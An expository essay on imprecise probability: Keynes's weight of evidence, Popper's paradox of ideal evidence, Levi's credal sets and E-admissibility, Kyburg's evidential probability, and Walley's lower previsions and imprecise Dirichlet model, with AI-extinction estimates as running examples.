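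Now suppose the mix is unknown and you consider every proportion of white balls equally likely. Without seeing a draw, your expected winnings are £5. After you see one ball, your best guess is its colour, which has a 2/3 chance of being right and raises your expected winnings to about £6.67. The first draw is therefore worth up to £1.67. Seeing a second ball adds weight but doesn't raise your expected winnings, because your chance of guessing correctly remains 2/3 on average. Seeing both a second and a third would raise that chance to 7/10, so those two draws together are worth about 33p.

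This calculation solves the stopping problem only for someone who can give a probability to every possible mix. Feduzi (2010), in *On Keynes's conception of the weight of evidence*, argues that people without such probabilities often judge how complete their information is, which requires some idea of their "relevant ignorance". He concludes that this does not give them a rational principle for stopping. Levi later also linked weight to the question of when inquiry should end.

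In Chapter XXVI, Keynes asked whether, when no more evidence is available and two options have equal probabilities, we should prefer the one whose probability rests on more knowledge. He found the question "highly perplexing" but leaned towards yes, at least when the options are otherwise equally good. He objected that the usual rule of multiplying each good by its probability ignores both weight and risk.

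To show how a rule could include them, he defined a coefficient c. If p is the probability of getting some good, q is the probability of not getting it (1 − p), and w is the weight on a scale from 0 to 1, then

c = 2pw / ((1 + q)(1 + w)).

You would multiply the value of the good by the coefficient c instead of the probability p. The coefficient is 1 when both the probability and the weight are 1, and 0 when either is 0.

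Suppose a bet pays £90 if you draw a white ball. Its expected value is £45 for either urn. If the known urn has a weight of 1, c is 1/3 and the bet is worth £30. The reduction from £45 is due to risk. If the unknown urn has a weight of 1/2, c is 2/9 and the bet is worth £20. The further reduction of £10 is due to the lower weight.

Under the formula, a bet on black from the unknown urn is also worth £20, because it has the same probability and weight as a bet on white. The two bets together are certain to pay £90, but their values add up to £40. If you were willing to sell each one for £21, a buyer could take both and leave you with a certain loss of £48. You could avoid this by treating £20 as the most you would pay for a bet and asking much more to sell one, but then no single value would describe your attitude to each bet.

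Keynes did not recommend the formula. He called the coefficient "conventional" and had no method for measuring w. He thought people often cannot even compare one value of w with another. He doubted that a more complicated function of probability would solve the problem, and suggested that people may need to judge directly what they ought to do.

Keynes still used the idea of weight in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). As Runde (1990) notes in *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments*, Keynes wrote there that it would be foolish to rely heavily on "very uncertain" matters when forming expectations. In a footnote, he explained that "very uncertain" does not mean "very improbable" and referred readers to his earlier chapter on weight.

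### Three later accounts of weight

Good used "weight of evidence" for something quite different. In his sense, the weight that evidence E gives to hypothesis H is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of E if H is true divided by the probability of E if H is false:

W = log [P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)].

Suppose the balls in an urn are either three-quarters white or three-quarters black. Drawing a white ball is three times as probable if the urn is mostly white as if it is mostly black, so a white ball gives the mostly-white hypothesis a weight of log 3, or about 0.48 in base 10. A black ball gives it a weight of −0.48. Adding these weights to the logarithm of the original odds gives the logarithm of the new odds. After 50 white balls and 50 black ones, the weights add up to 0, so the odds are the same as at the start.

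For Keynes, those 100 draws have added a great deal of weight. Good's quantity measures how far evidence shifts the balance between hypotheses, so its positive and negative values can cancel out. Adding up the absolute values would not turn it into Keynes's weight, because the total would depend on how the same evidence was reported. The 100 separate draws would total about 48, but a single report of "50 white and 50 black" would score 0 because it is equally probable under both hypotheses.

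The economist Jochen Runde questioned Keynes's claim that relevant evidence always adds weight. Keynes called weight the amount of relevant evidence, but he also described it as a balance between relevant knowledge and relevant ignorance. On this second description, new evidence can lower weight by showing you how much you don't know. Suppose you think five facts are relevant to a question and you know four of them. A specialist then tells you one new relevant fact and mentions 14 others that nobody has established. You know one more fact than before, but your share of the relevant facts has fallen from four out of five to five out of 20. Brekel defends this relative interpretation in *A very confusing problem*.

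Keynes could reply that the ignorance was there all along and only your estimate of it has changed. That would preserve his rule, but the relative interpretation better explains his interest in how complete a person's information is. It also fits the familiar case of a person who studies the risks of AI for a month and has more evidence about extinction than before, but may reasonably feel less able to judge it after discovering how many relevant questions are open.

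Peden also rejects Keynes's rule, partly because of an example from Brian Weatherson. Before anyone looks at your opponent's poker hand, the chance that it is a straight flush (five consecutive cards of the same suit) is exactly 40 in 2,598,960. If you then study your opponent's face, tone of voice and past bluffs, you have more evidence but may no longer have an exact probability.

Peden's example uses an urn of 90 red tickets and 10 blue ones. A ticket drawn at random has a 10% chance of being blue. You then learn that the ticket will come from the top of the urn, where between 20% and 100% of the tickets are blue. Peden concludes that the weight of your evidence has fallen.

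The philosopher James Joyce separates the weight and balance of evidence from its specificity, which is how sharply it discriminates between a claim and the alternatives. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, evidence that a coin's chance of heads is 2/3 is specific, while evidence that it is somewhere between 2/3 and 1 is not. These distinctions allow another interpretation of Peden's example, in which the weight has risen because you know more about the draw, but your evidence has become less specific.

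This seems a better description, because it preserves the fact that you have learned something. It also gives a more promising reason for refusing to give a number. The unknown urn shows that a small amount of evidence can be compatible with an exact probability, whereas "between 20% and 100%" gives no obvious reason to choose one figure over another. Anyone who uses the width of a probability range to measure weight has to explain how to avoid confusing weight with specificity.

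Balanced evidence can also hide differences in weight. The Encyclopedia notes that evidence may be balanced because there is too little of it or because different pieces conflict. A juror who has heard nothing and a juror who has heard ten good witnesses on each side might both say 50%.

### Popper's paradox and the Bayesian reply

In 1958, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that weight creates a paradox for theories that treat probability as a degree of rational belief. Stigler (2024), in *Bayesian issues in the 1950s*, reproduces the argument. The probability that an untested penny will land heads on a particular future toss is 1/2. If a report then shows that a million tosses produced 500,000 heads, give or take 20, the probability is still 1/2. Popper concluded that the theory must treat the report as irrelevant and so justify the same degree of belief with or without the million observations.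 He called this the paradox of ideal evidence.

Keynes's strict definition of relevance seems to avoid the paradox. The report implies that there were at least 499,980 heads. If you had considered every possible bias equally likely and learned only this, your probability of heads would rise to about 75%. The report also implies that there were at most 500,020 heads, and learning only that would lower your probability to about 25%. Since these parts of the report are relevant, the whole report adds weight even though their effects cancel out.

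But the strict definition counts too much evidence as relevant. Suppose a coin has landed heads, which has no bearing on tomorrow's weather. It follows that either the coin landed heads or it will rain tomorrow. If the probability of rain was 50%, learning only this either-or statement would raise it to 2/3, because the statement rules out tails with dry weather. Almost any fact has a "part" that is relevant to rain in this way, so Keynes's definition needs a restriction on what counts as a part.

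Leonard Savage gave a different answer in a letter to Popper. He saw nothing strange in giving 1/2 to heads for two very different reasons, and pointed out that the difference shows up in other probabilities. After a million balanced tosses, the probability of two heads in a row is about 1/4, if you have ruled out patterns such as alternating heads and tails. With an untested coin, it should be more than 1/4, because a first head is some evidence that the coin favours heads. Popper did not address this point in his reply, and he reprinted his argument almost unchanged in 1959.

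Stigler thinks Popper attacked "a straw Bayesian" who works only with averages. A real Bayesian has a probability distribution over the possible biases of the coin. The distribution may have an average of 1/2 both before and after the million tosses, but afterwards it is tightly concentrated around that value.

That concentration makes the credence resilient, meaning that new evidence would hardly move it. Keynes had similarly remarked that the more people know about a phenomenon, the less each new observation usually changes their opinion.

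Statisticians often describe opinions about a coin's bias with a family of curves called beta distributions. Under a curve written Beta(a, b), the credence in heads on the next toss is a/(a + b). Observing a head adds 1 to a, and observing a tail adds 1 to b. Beta(1, 1) treats every possible bias as equally likely. Someone who starts there and sees 99 heads and 99 tails ends up with Beta(100, 100). Both curves give heads a probability of 1/2, but they respond very differently to new tosses:

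| | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(100, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in heads on the next toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same credence after one head | 2/3, or 0.667 | 101/201, or 0.5025 |
| The same credence after ten heads in a row | 11/12, or 0.917 | 110/210, or 0.524 |
| Credence in two heads in a row, before any new toss | 0.333 | 0.251 |

The precise Bayesian can therefore give a single number and still represent the difference between having much evidence and having little. Two people who both put the probability of extinction at 5% can differ in how much a strong new argument would change their estimates. Each could report this separately, as people do when they attach a confidence level to an estimate.

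However, resilience does not explain where the distribution comes from. Beta(1, 1), Beta(2, 2) and Beta(½, ½) all initially give heads a probability of 1/2, but after one head they give 0.667, 0.6 and 0.75. A person who knows nothing about the coin has no evidence for choosing among them. Laplace's rule of succession also gives the first figure, 2/3, after one success, and Keynes doubted that ignorance could justify such exact numbers. Anyone who thinks 1/2 is too precise for an untested coin has even more reason to object to a full distribution.

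A credence can also be resilient without being based on much evidence. Someone could adopt Beta(100, 100) on a hunch and barely change their credence after ten heads in a row. In a message recorded in 1957, Savage said he was so sure extrasensory perception does not exist that it would take tremendous amounts of data to persuade him otherwise. He may have been right, but the strength of his resistance does not show how much evidence he had.

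A credence can also rest on excellent evidence and still change easily. In a later chapter of the *Treatise*, Keynes imagines a coin that has either two heads or two tails. Suppose you have watched a factory make equal numbers of each kind and seen someone pick one at random. You then have excellent evidence for giving 1/2 to heads on the first toss, but the result of that toss will move your credence in heads on the next one to 0 or 1. A credence may be resilient to some kinds of evidence and not others, so anyone who calls an estimate resilient has to say which kinds they mean. That is harder for human extinction than for a coin, because there is no series of similar trials to observe.

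Resilience also doesn't answer Keynes's question about decisions. If you can bet only once on a white ball, without seeing any draws first, the precise Bayesian values the bet equally for both urns, even though seeing some draws would change the credence for the unknown urn more. Someone who still prefers the known urn must be either making a mistake or using a rule of choice that depends on more than expected value.

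## Levi's indeterminate probabilities

Isaac Levi offered another explanation of why someone might prefer to bet on an urn whose contents they know. They may have no single credence in drawing a white ball from the other urn, and so no single expected value for that bet. Levi set out his theory in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974) and developed it in his book *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). The theory represents a state of belief by a set of probability functions, each of which assigns a number to every claim under consideration and obeys the rules of probability.

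### From full beliefs to a credal set

The theory starts with what a person takes for certain. The 1974 paper opens by remarking that people who claim to be certain of nothing are deceiving themselves. For example, someone who draws marbles from an urn to estimate the mix of colours normally assumes that they can see the colours correctly. Levi calls everything a person takes for certain, along with its logical consequences, their state of full belief, K. K includes background theories as well as observations. People use probabilities to distinguish among the possibilities that K leaves open.

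These probabilities depend on both K and a rule, C, that gives the appropriate credences for any state of full belief the person might have. Levi calls this rule a confirmational commitment. Keynes thought logic supplies it. Levi (2007), in *Probability Logic and Logical Probability*, sides with Ramsey and denies that logic singles out one rule. Two reasonable people who fully believe the same things about AI may therefore have different credences in extinction.

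Applying the rule to the person's full beliefs gives C(K), which is their credal set. This is a set of probability functions that together represent one state of belief. Levi calls the functions in it permissible, because the person has not ruled out using any of them to calculate expected values. If P is the credal set, the lower and upper probabilities of a claim X are

lower(X) = the smallest value of p(X) for any p in P,

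upper(X) = the largest value of p(X) for any p in P.

The upper probability of a claim is 1 minus the lower probability of its denial. If the range for extinction by AI is 3% to 8%, the range for no extinction by AI is 92% to 97%.

Levi requires the set to contain at least one function if the person's full beliefs are consistent. Every function in it must give probability 1 to whatever the person fully believes. The set must also contain all weighted averages of its members, a controversial requirement discussed below. Someone who learns only E must update every function in the set on E.

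Suppose one function in your set assigns a probability of 40% to humans building AI by 2100 that outperforms them at everything, and 2% to extinction by AI. Another assigns 80% and 8%, and the rest are weighted averages of these two. Your range for extinction is 2% to 8%. As before, assume that extinction by AI is impossible without such AI. If you learn only that such AI will be built, the first function's probability of extinction rises to 2/40, or 5%, and the second's to 8/80, or 10%. The averages fall in between, so your new range is 5% to 10%.

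Levi requires this kind of updating only while a person keeps the same rule C. You might change C if, for example, you decided that you had trusted analogies between AI and earlier technologies too much. Your view of what the facts support would then have changed without your learning a new fact, and your new credences need not come from updating the old ones. Levi complains in *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View* that theories that cover only credences do not distinguish changing C from updating on new facts.

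### Imprecise and indeterminate credences

For Levi, an imprecise credence is a definite one that its owner has measured or reported badly, like the hidden number in the black box, so at most one probability function in the set matches what the person believes. An indeterminate credence is a considered refusal to pick among the probabilities that the evidence leaves permissible, and the whole set is the state of belief. Later writers mostly use "imprecise" for both, as the name "imprecise probability" shows.

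Human limitations don't separate the two cases. Levi points out that people forget things, miscalculate and get upset, which makes it hard to live up to any standard of rationality, including his own. Someone whose evidence permits probabilities from 3% to 8% might hastily say "5% to 10%". Better questioning would correct the answer to 3% to 8%, which is still a range.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey suggested in 1984 that Levi's sets already had a place in Bayesian theory. In Jeffrey's theory, a complete ranking of a person's preferences may fit many different probability functions, each paired with a suitable measure of how much the person values the outcomes. Levi replied that someone with indeterminate credences does not have a complete ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey later withdrew the suggestion.

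### Why a definite number would be arbitrary

Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. You can give probability 1/3 to drawing a red ball and 2/3 to drawing a black or yellow one. But you have no evidence about how to divide the 2/3 between black and yellow, so the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Levi recommends a credal set that contains every possible division. Choosing one division would be arbitrary because you have no more evidence for it than for the others.

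The obvious alternative is to split the 2/3 equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jeffrey as saying he would adopt equal probabilities in such cases as "a precise characterization of my uncertainty". But if you give 1/3 to black, you have to value bets on black and red equally, even though you know how many red balls there are and not how many black ones. Jeffrey could accept this because he thought equal probabilities can represent ignorance, whereas Levi thought that assigning them means holding an opinion that ignorance doesn't support.

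Levi also argues from how people change their minds. Suppose you put extinction by AI at 2% and a colleague with the same evidence puts it at 20%. You begin to suspect that you have weighed the evidence badly. If you reconsider while relying on your 2%, you assume that your way of weighing it was right, and if you switch to 20% first, you assume that your colleague's was. People whose full beliefs are challenged can avoid this problem by suspending judgment, and Levi thinks they need to be able to do the same with probabilities. A credal set that includes both 2% and 20% lets them do so because it leaves the question open, whereas moving to 11% would rule out both figures.

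A Bayesian could answer that you should assign each way of weighing the evidence a probability of being the better one. Giving each 50% would bring you back to 11%. But you would then need a reason for the 50%, which raises the same problem. Levi's argument is therefore a good reason to allow credal sets, at least while people are reconsidering their methods. It is less helpful for deciding how wide a set should be. The figures of 2% and 20% came from a disagreement between two people, and a third colleague who said 60% would widen the range without adding evidence about AI.

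### Conflict and weighted averages

Levi also uses credal sets to represent conflict. He proposes that two people who want to investigate a question together should start from the full beliefs they share and permit every probability function that either of them permits. You and your colleague would then have a joint range of 2% to 20%. A single person may be in the same position, for instance if they are drawn to 2% when thinking about past technologies and to 20% when thinking about how little anyone understands AI.

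The joint set must also be convex, which means that it contains all weighted averages of its members. If p and q are in the set, so is every function that gives each claim X the value

λp(X) + (1 − λ)q(X),

where λ is a number from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Levi's reason from *The Enterprise of Knowledge*, which is that such averages "have all the earmarks of potential resolutions of the conflict". He thought that people who suspend judgment between two views should not rule out possible compromises in advance. The Encyclopedia's author finds it unclear why only weighted averages should count as compromises.

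With a single claim, the demand simply fills the gap between 2% and 20%. With two claims, it causes trouble. Claims X and Y are independent, according to a probability function, if the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. Learning one then makes no difference to the other. Suppose p and q both treat X and Y as independent, but p gives each of them 1/3 and q gives each of them 2/3:

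| | p | q | Equal average of p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Y | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| X and Y | 1/9 | 4/9 | 5/18 |
| Product of the separate probabilities | 1/9 | 4/9 | 1/4 |
| X, after learning Y | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/9 |

The average gives X and Y together a probability of 5/18, but independence would require 1/4. Independence also fails for every other weighted average of p and q. The probability of both claims exceeds the product of their separate probabilities by λ(1 − λ)/9, which is zero only for p and q themselves.

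Sometimes this is reasonable, as with heads on two tosses of an untested coin. But suppose X is rain in Lima tomorrow and Y is a certain horse winning a race in Tokyo. You and a colleague disagree about how likely each is, but agree that neither has any bearing on the other. It would be strange if a compromise between you made you both raise your credence in rain because the horse had won.

The psychologist Duncan Luce raised this difficulty when Levi first presented his ideas in the 1970s. Levi replied that when credences are indeterminate, we can judge whether one claim is relevant to another only for the credal set as a whole. By that standard, Y is irrelevant to X in the example, because the range for X stays at 1/3 to 2/3 after every function is updated on Y or on its denial.

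This reply preserves the range, but every function in the set except p and q still treats the weather and the race as connected. That matters because Levi's decision rule considers the functions one at a time. The statistician and philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld and two colleagues later raised further objections to convexity. Levi continued to defend convexity, but noted that his argument for giving up single probability functions does not depend on it. Someone who finds the example convincing can keep the credal set and leave out the averages.

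### Choosing with a credal set

An option is E-admissible (E for expected value) if it has the highest expected value, or ties for the highest, under at least one probability function in the credal set. Levi held that a rational person chooses only E-admissible options.

Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, gives an example that also works with a coin. You know nothing about the coin's bias, so your range for heads is 0 to 1. Someone offers you a bet that wins $55 if it lands heads and loses $45 if it lands tails. If the probability of heads is x, the expected value of the bet in dollars is

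55x − 45(1 − x) = 100x − 45.

This is positive if x is above 45% and negative if x is below it. Your range includes values on both sides, so accepting and declining are both E-admissible.

You can then apply a second test, which compares the E-admissible options by their worst cases, meaning the lowest expected value each has under any function in the set. That is −$45 for accepting and $0 for declining, so you decline. Levi allowed this test but did not require it. He thought that people who use it when their beliefs don't settle the choice are expressing what they care about, not a pessimistic judgment that the coin will probably land tails.

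The same two steps apply to the earlier insurance decision, in which cover was worth buying if the probability of a catastrophe was above about 4.6%. For someone whose range is 3% to 8%, buying and not buying are both E-admissible. The worst-case test then favours insurance, because at 8% going uninsured is about as good as having £8,300 for certain, while insurance leaves £9,000 for certain.

Now suppose you can choose either the original bet or its opposite, which wins $55 on tails and loses $45 on heads. You can also decline both. Whatever the probability of heads, at least one of the bets has an expected value of $5 or more. Declining is therefore no longer E-admissible, so the worst-case test cannot select it, even though it is the safest option. It seems odd that offering a second bet should make it irrational to refuse both, when you could reasonably refuse the first on its own. Levi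 accepted this as a consequence of having options that a person cannot rank. Walley's rule, which compares options only in pairs, would allow you to decline.

Suppose instead that you are offered the first bet on Monday and the opposite bet on Tuesday, about the same toss. If your credence is indeterminate, you may decline both times, just as you could refuse both to buy and to sell the extinction ticket. Walley worried that you would miss a guaranteed profit, because the two bets together pay $10 whichever way the coin lands. Levi answered that if you expect both offers, you should treat them as one decision and accept both. If you don't expect the second, declining the first is not a mistake.

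Convexity can affect which options are allowed. Suppose instead that each bet wins $45 or loses $55. Declining is then best if the probability of heads is between 45% and 55%. If your credal set contained only two functions, one giving heads a probability of 0 and the other 1, declining would never be best. Convexity requires the set to include their weighted averages, some of which fall in that range, so declining becomes E-admissible and a person torn between the two extreme views may decline.

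### Weight and the end of inquiry

Keynes could not say how much evidence is enough. Levi connects the weight of evidence with this question. He thinks an inquiry can end when the evidence is good enough for the inquirer to add an answer to their full beliefs. He denies that a probability can measure whether an answer has enough support to end an inquiry. That also depends on how much the inquirer would learn by accepting the answer and how willing they are to risk an error.

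His rule applies to a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. If the credal set contains a single function p, the inquirer should reject answer h when

p(h) < q × M(h).

M(h) is the value of the information gained by rejecting h, on a scale where the values for all the answers add up to 1. The number q, from 0 to 1, is higher when the inquirer is more willing to risk rejecting the true answer. Suppose exactly one of ten components in a machine is faulty and ruling out any of them would be equally informative, so M is 1/10 for each. If q is 1/2, the inquirer rules out a component when its probability of being faulty is below 5%.

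With a larger credal set, the inquirer rules out a component only if every function in the set gives it a probability below 5%. A component with a range of 2% to 4% is ruled out, but one with a range of 2% to 8% is not. Once only one component is left, the inquirer has an answer and can stop inquiring. This replaces Keynes's problem of measuring weight with a more manageable one, though the stopping point depends partly on the choice of q, which no evidence can settle.

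Very wide ranges make it impossible to reach a conclusion. Suppose your range for each component is 0 to 1, and a test result is ten times as probable if the first component is faulty as if it is not. The result multiplies the odds of a fault by ten under every probability function between the extremes, but some functions gave the fault a probability so close to 0 that it is still close to 0 afterwards. The range remains 0 to 1, and no amount of similar evidence will narrow it.

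Levi has the inquirer adopt a narrower set before the tests begin by dropping any function that would rule out a component in advance. In the example, this leaves the functions that give every component at least 5%. Since the other nine must share at least 45%, each component starts with a range of 5% to 55%. Levi concedes that these figures depend on what the inquirer wants to know, and says that stating this openly at least exposes it to criticism. But his objection to definite numbers, that the evidence did not support them, also applies to 5% and 55%.

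### Kyburg's evidential probability

The philosopher Henry Kyburg developed a rival theory in which probability ranges come from known frequencies. If you know that between 80 and 90 of the 100 balls in an urn are red, the probability of drawing a red ball is 80% to 90%. Kyburg agreed with Keynes that the evidence settles what a person's credences should be. On his view, two people with the same evidence about AI should give the same range for the probability of extinction, whereas Levi allows them to differ.

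An event usually belongs to several groups, or reference classes, with different frequencies, so Kyburg needed rules for choosing among them. If the frequency range for a more specific class contains the range for a more general one, Kyburg uses the general class, because its range is narrower and the two do not conflict.

Levi attacks this rule with an example. Urn C holds 90 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn D holds 10 black balls and 90 white ones. Somebody picks an urn by a method you know nothing about and draws a ball at random. Whichever urn it is, the ball has a 90% probability of being that urn's more common colour. You then see that the ball is black, so it is its urn's more common colour only if it came from urn C.

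You don't know what proportion of black balls drawn in this way come from urn C, so this more specific class gives a range of 0 to 1. Under Kyburg's rule, you keep the 90% from the general class, so you give 90% to urn C, although your range for urn C was 0 to 1 before you saw the ball.

Levi would update every function in the set. If a function gives urn C a probability of x before the draw, it gives

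0.9x / (0.9x + 0.1(1 − x))

after a black ball. This is 90% if x is 50%, but only 50% if x is 10%. Since x could be anything, the range for urn C remains 0 to 1. The main disagreement between the two theories is about this step. Levi agrees with Bayesians that new credences must come from updating the old ones as long as the person's rule C stays the same, and he accuses Kyburg of promising "something for nothing". Kyburg allows known frequencies to override the updating.

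In Kyburg's defence, someone who always guesses "C" after a black ball and "D" after a white one will be right about 90% of the time in the long run, however the urns are picked. But that is the success rate for all guesses together. If the person picking the urn chooses D nine times out of ten, half of the black balls will come from D, so a guess of "C" after a black ball will be right only half the time. Levi's answer allows for this possibility, but it also means that the range would stay at 0 to 1 no matter how many black balls were drawn, with replacement, from the same urn.

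## Walley's lower and upper probabilities

Peter Walley starts with the bets a person would accept and shows that consistent betting prices lead to much the same sets of probability functions from which Levi works out the permitted choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Walley's book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) did much to popularize the term "imprecise probability" and was until recently the most complete account of the theory.

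Walley extended de Finetti's work on betting. De Finetti assumed that if you won't buy a bet at a given price, you must be willing to sell it at that price. The British statistician C. A. B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and Peter Williams considered a weaker one in a 1975 paper first printed in 2007. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* names both as sources for Walley's theory.

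### Buying and selling prices

For Walley, the lower probability of a claim is the highest price at which you would buy a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. The upper probability is the lowest price at which you would sell the ticket. If you would buy the ticket on extinction by AI for up to 3p and sell it for 8p or more, your lower probability is 3% and your upper probability is 8%. At a price of 5p, you can decline both to buy and to sell. De Finetti's single fair price is the special case in which the two prices are the same. The quotes from Lloyd's that Keynes discussed are selling prices, so they give only upper probabilities.

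Selling the extinction ticket for 8p has the same results as buying a ticket on no extinction for 92p. Either way, you gain 8p if humanity survives and lose 92p if it doesn't. This is why the upper probability of a claim is 1 minus the lower probability of its denial, as it was for Levi.

*A gentle introduction to imprecise probability models*, a set of slides from SIPTA, the field's research society, also interprets the two numbers in terms of evidence. The lower probability measures the evidence for a claim, and the upper probability measures the lack of evidence against it. Someone with no evidence either way would pay nothing for the ticket and sell it only for the full £1, so their lower probability is 0 and their upper probability is 1.

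Walley applied the same idea to gambles, which are rewards of any size that depend on something uncertain. For example, a gamble might pay £10 if it rains tomorrow, £4 if it is cloudy but dry, and nothing if it is sunny. Your lower prevision for the gamble is the highest price you would pay for it, and your upper prevision is the lowest price at which you would sell it. The lower probability of an event is the lower prevision of a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. These definitions assume that each extra pound is worth the same to you and that you neither like nor dislike risk for its own sake.

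You can work out the value of any gamble from exact probabilities. With probabilities of 50% for rain, 30% for dry cloud and 20% for sun, the gamble is worth £6.20. Ranges don't always contain enough information to do this. Suppose your only opinion about the weather is that rain is at least as probable as dry cloud. You should then be willing to accept a free gamble that wins £1 if it rains and loses £1 if it is cloudy but dry.

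Your opinion gives a range of 0 to 1 for rain, 0 to 1/2 for dry cloud and 0 to 1 for sun. But those ranges also allow a probability of 0 for rain and 1/2 for dry cloud, in which case the gamble would lose 50p on average. A lower prevision of 0 for the gamble preserves the comparison between rain and dry cloud, which the ranges lose. Keynes thought that many probabilities allow such comparisons and nothing more exact, so this is an important advantage of previsions over ranges.

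### What makes prices consistent

The weakest requirement is that your prices avoid sure loss, which means that nobody can make a Dutch book against you by selling you gambles at prices you have agreed to pay.

Prices that avoid sure loss can still be unreasonable. *Convex Imprecise Previsions* points out that the requirement allows you to value a gamble at less than the smallest amount it could pay. For example, you could refuse to pay more than 80p for something certain to return at least £1.

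Walley's stronger requirement, coherence, rules this out. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol are the only candidates in an election. You would pay up to 30p for a ticket on Ann, 20p for one on Bob, and 40p for one that pays if either Ann or Bob wins. No combination of these purchases is certain to lose money. But you are willing to buy the first two tickets for a total of 50p, and together they pay the same as the third, so 40p can't be the most you would pay for the third.

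The test for coherence combines gambles you would buy and at most one that you sell at your stated buying price. If you bought the tickets on Ann and Bob for 50p and sold the third for 40p, you would lose 10p whoever won. Nobody can take this 10p from you, because you never agreed to sell at 40p. The loss only shows that your stated maximum buying price for the third ticket is too low.

If you have a lower prevision for every gamble, your prices are coherent when they meet three conditions. For any gambles f and g, and any positive number λ,

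lower(f) ≥ the smallest amount that f can pay,

lower(f + g) ≥ lower(f) + lower(g),

lower(λf) = λ × lower(f).

The "≥" in the second condition allows imprecision. For an untested coin, you might pay only 30p for a ticket on heads and 30p for a ticket on tails, but you should pay £1 for the two together. Replacing the "≥" with "=" gives de Finetti's theory, in which every price is an expected value under one probability function.

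People usually have prices for only a few gambles. The natural extension of those prices works out what they imply about all other gambles. It is the smallest coherent lower prevision that is at least as high as every stated price. It has to be the smallest so that it adds no commitments beyond those you already have. In the election example, it raises the price of the third ticket from 40p to 50p and leaves the other two unchanged. *n-Monotone exact functionals* (2008) notes that a natural extension exists exactly when the original prices avoid sure loss.

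The lower envelope theorem connects lower previsions with Levi's credal sets. It states that a lower prevision is coherent if and only if there is a set of probability functions such that, for every gamble, the lower prevision is the smallest expected value that any function in the set gives. For example, if the functions give a gamble expected values ranging from £2 to £5, its lower prevision is £2. So someone with coherent prices behaves as if they had a credal set, even if they have never thought about probability functions.

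Imprecise probabilities have almost the same justification as exact ones. De Finetti showed that avoiding a Dutch book requires a single probability function if you must always be willing to either buy or sell a bet at any given price. Without that assumption, coherence requires only a set of probability functions.

A person's credal set can't always be identified from their buying and selling prices. Suppose your set contains only two functions, and you add all their weighted averages, as Levi would require. A gamble's expected value under an average lies between its values under the original two, so the smallest and largest values don't change, and neither do your prices. *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) notes that each coherent lower prevision corresponds to exactly one closed convex set, meaning one that includes its boundary and all averages.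 Buying and selling prices therefore can't settle the dispute about convexity, although convexity can affect which options are E-admissible.

### Working out a range from two exact probabilities

Suppose you give claims X and Y probabilities of exactly 0.6 and 0.7, but you don't know how the claims are connected. Keynes's method already gave a range of 0.3 to 0.6 for the probability that both are true. Natural extension gives the same range and also shows how it follows from the bets you would accept.

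You would pay £1.30 in total for a ticket on X and a ticket on Y. Together they pay £2 if both claims are true, £1 if only one is and nothing if neither is. Subtracting £1 from each amount gives a gamble that pays £1, nothing or −£1, and you should be willing to pay 30p for it. A ticket on "X and Y" pays £1 if both are true and nothing otherwise, so it is never worse than this gamble. You should therefore be willing to pay at least 30p for that ticket.

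The upper limit is simpler. You would sell a ticket on X for 60p. A ticket on "X and Y" never pays more than a ticket on X, so you should be willing to sell it for 60p too.

Neither limit can be improved, because there are probability functions that fit your two judgments and reach them:

| | X and Y | X only | Y only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As little overlap as possible | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
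| X and Y independent | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| As much overlap as possible | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The same three functions give "X or Y" probabilities of 1, 0.88 and 0.7, so its range is 0.7 to 1. Two claims can therefore have exact probabilities while their combinations have wide ranges.

### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Natural extension derives what your existing prices imply, but it doesn't provide a starting point when you know nothing. Walley proposed one in 1996 for problems with repeated observations. The main example in his *Inferences from Multinomial Data* is a closed bag of coloured marbles whose contents are completely unknown. Someone draws six marbles, which are blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, and must judge how probable it is that the next one will be red.

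A standard Bayesian answer treats every possible mix of colours as equally likely before the first draw. The result then depends on how you list the colours. If you distinguish only "red" and "not red", the probability of red after the six draws is 2/8, or 25%. If you list red, blue, green and "other", it is 2/10, or 20%. Walley thought the answer should not depend on this choice, especially when you don't know which colours are possible.

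His solution, the imprecise Dirichlet model, uses a set of starting distributions. With only two outcomes, such as red and not red, these are the beta distributions described earlier. A number s fixes their total strength, so the set contains every curve

Beta(st, s(1 − t)), where t is between 0 and 1.

Before any draws, a curve gives red a probability of t. Since t can be anything between 0 and 1, the range for red is 0 to 1. If k of the first n marbles are red, updating changes the probability under each curve to (k + st)/(n + s). The lower probability comes from letting t approach 0 and the upper probability from letting it approach 1, so the range is

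k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s).

Dirichlet distributions extend the method to more than two colours, and the range for red stays the same however you list the others. Here are some results with s = 2:

| Red marbles drawn | Lower probability | Upper probability | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draws yet | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 6 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| 5 in 10 | 0.417 | 0.583 | 0.167 |
| 50 in 100 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.020 |
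| 0 in 100 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

A Bayesian who starts with Beta(1, 1) would give red a probability of 1/2 after no draws, after 5 reds in 10 draws and after 50 in 100. Walley's range narrows across these cases, even though it starts at 0 to 1, because the fixed value of s limits how much any curve in the set can offset the evidence.

### Choosing s and handling events that have never happened

You can think of s as a number of imaginary extra draws. The lower probability assumes that none of them were red, and the upper probability assumes that they all were. After n real draws, the width of the range is s/(n + s), so s is also the number of real draws needed to halve the width from its initial value of 1.

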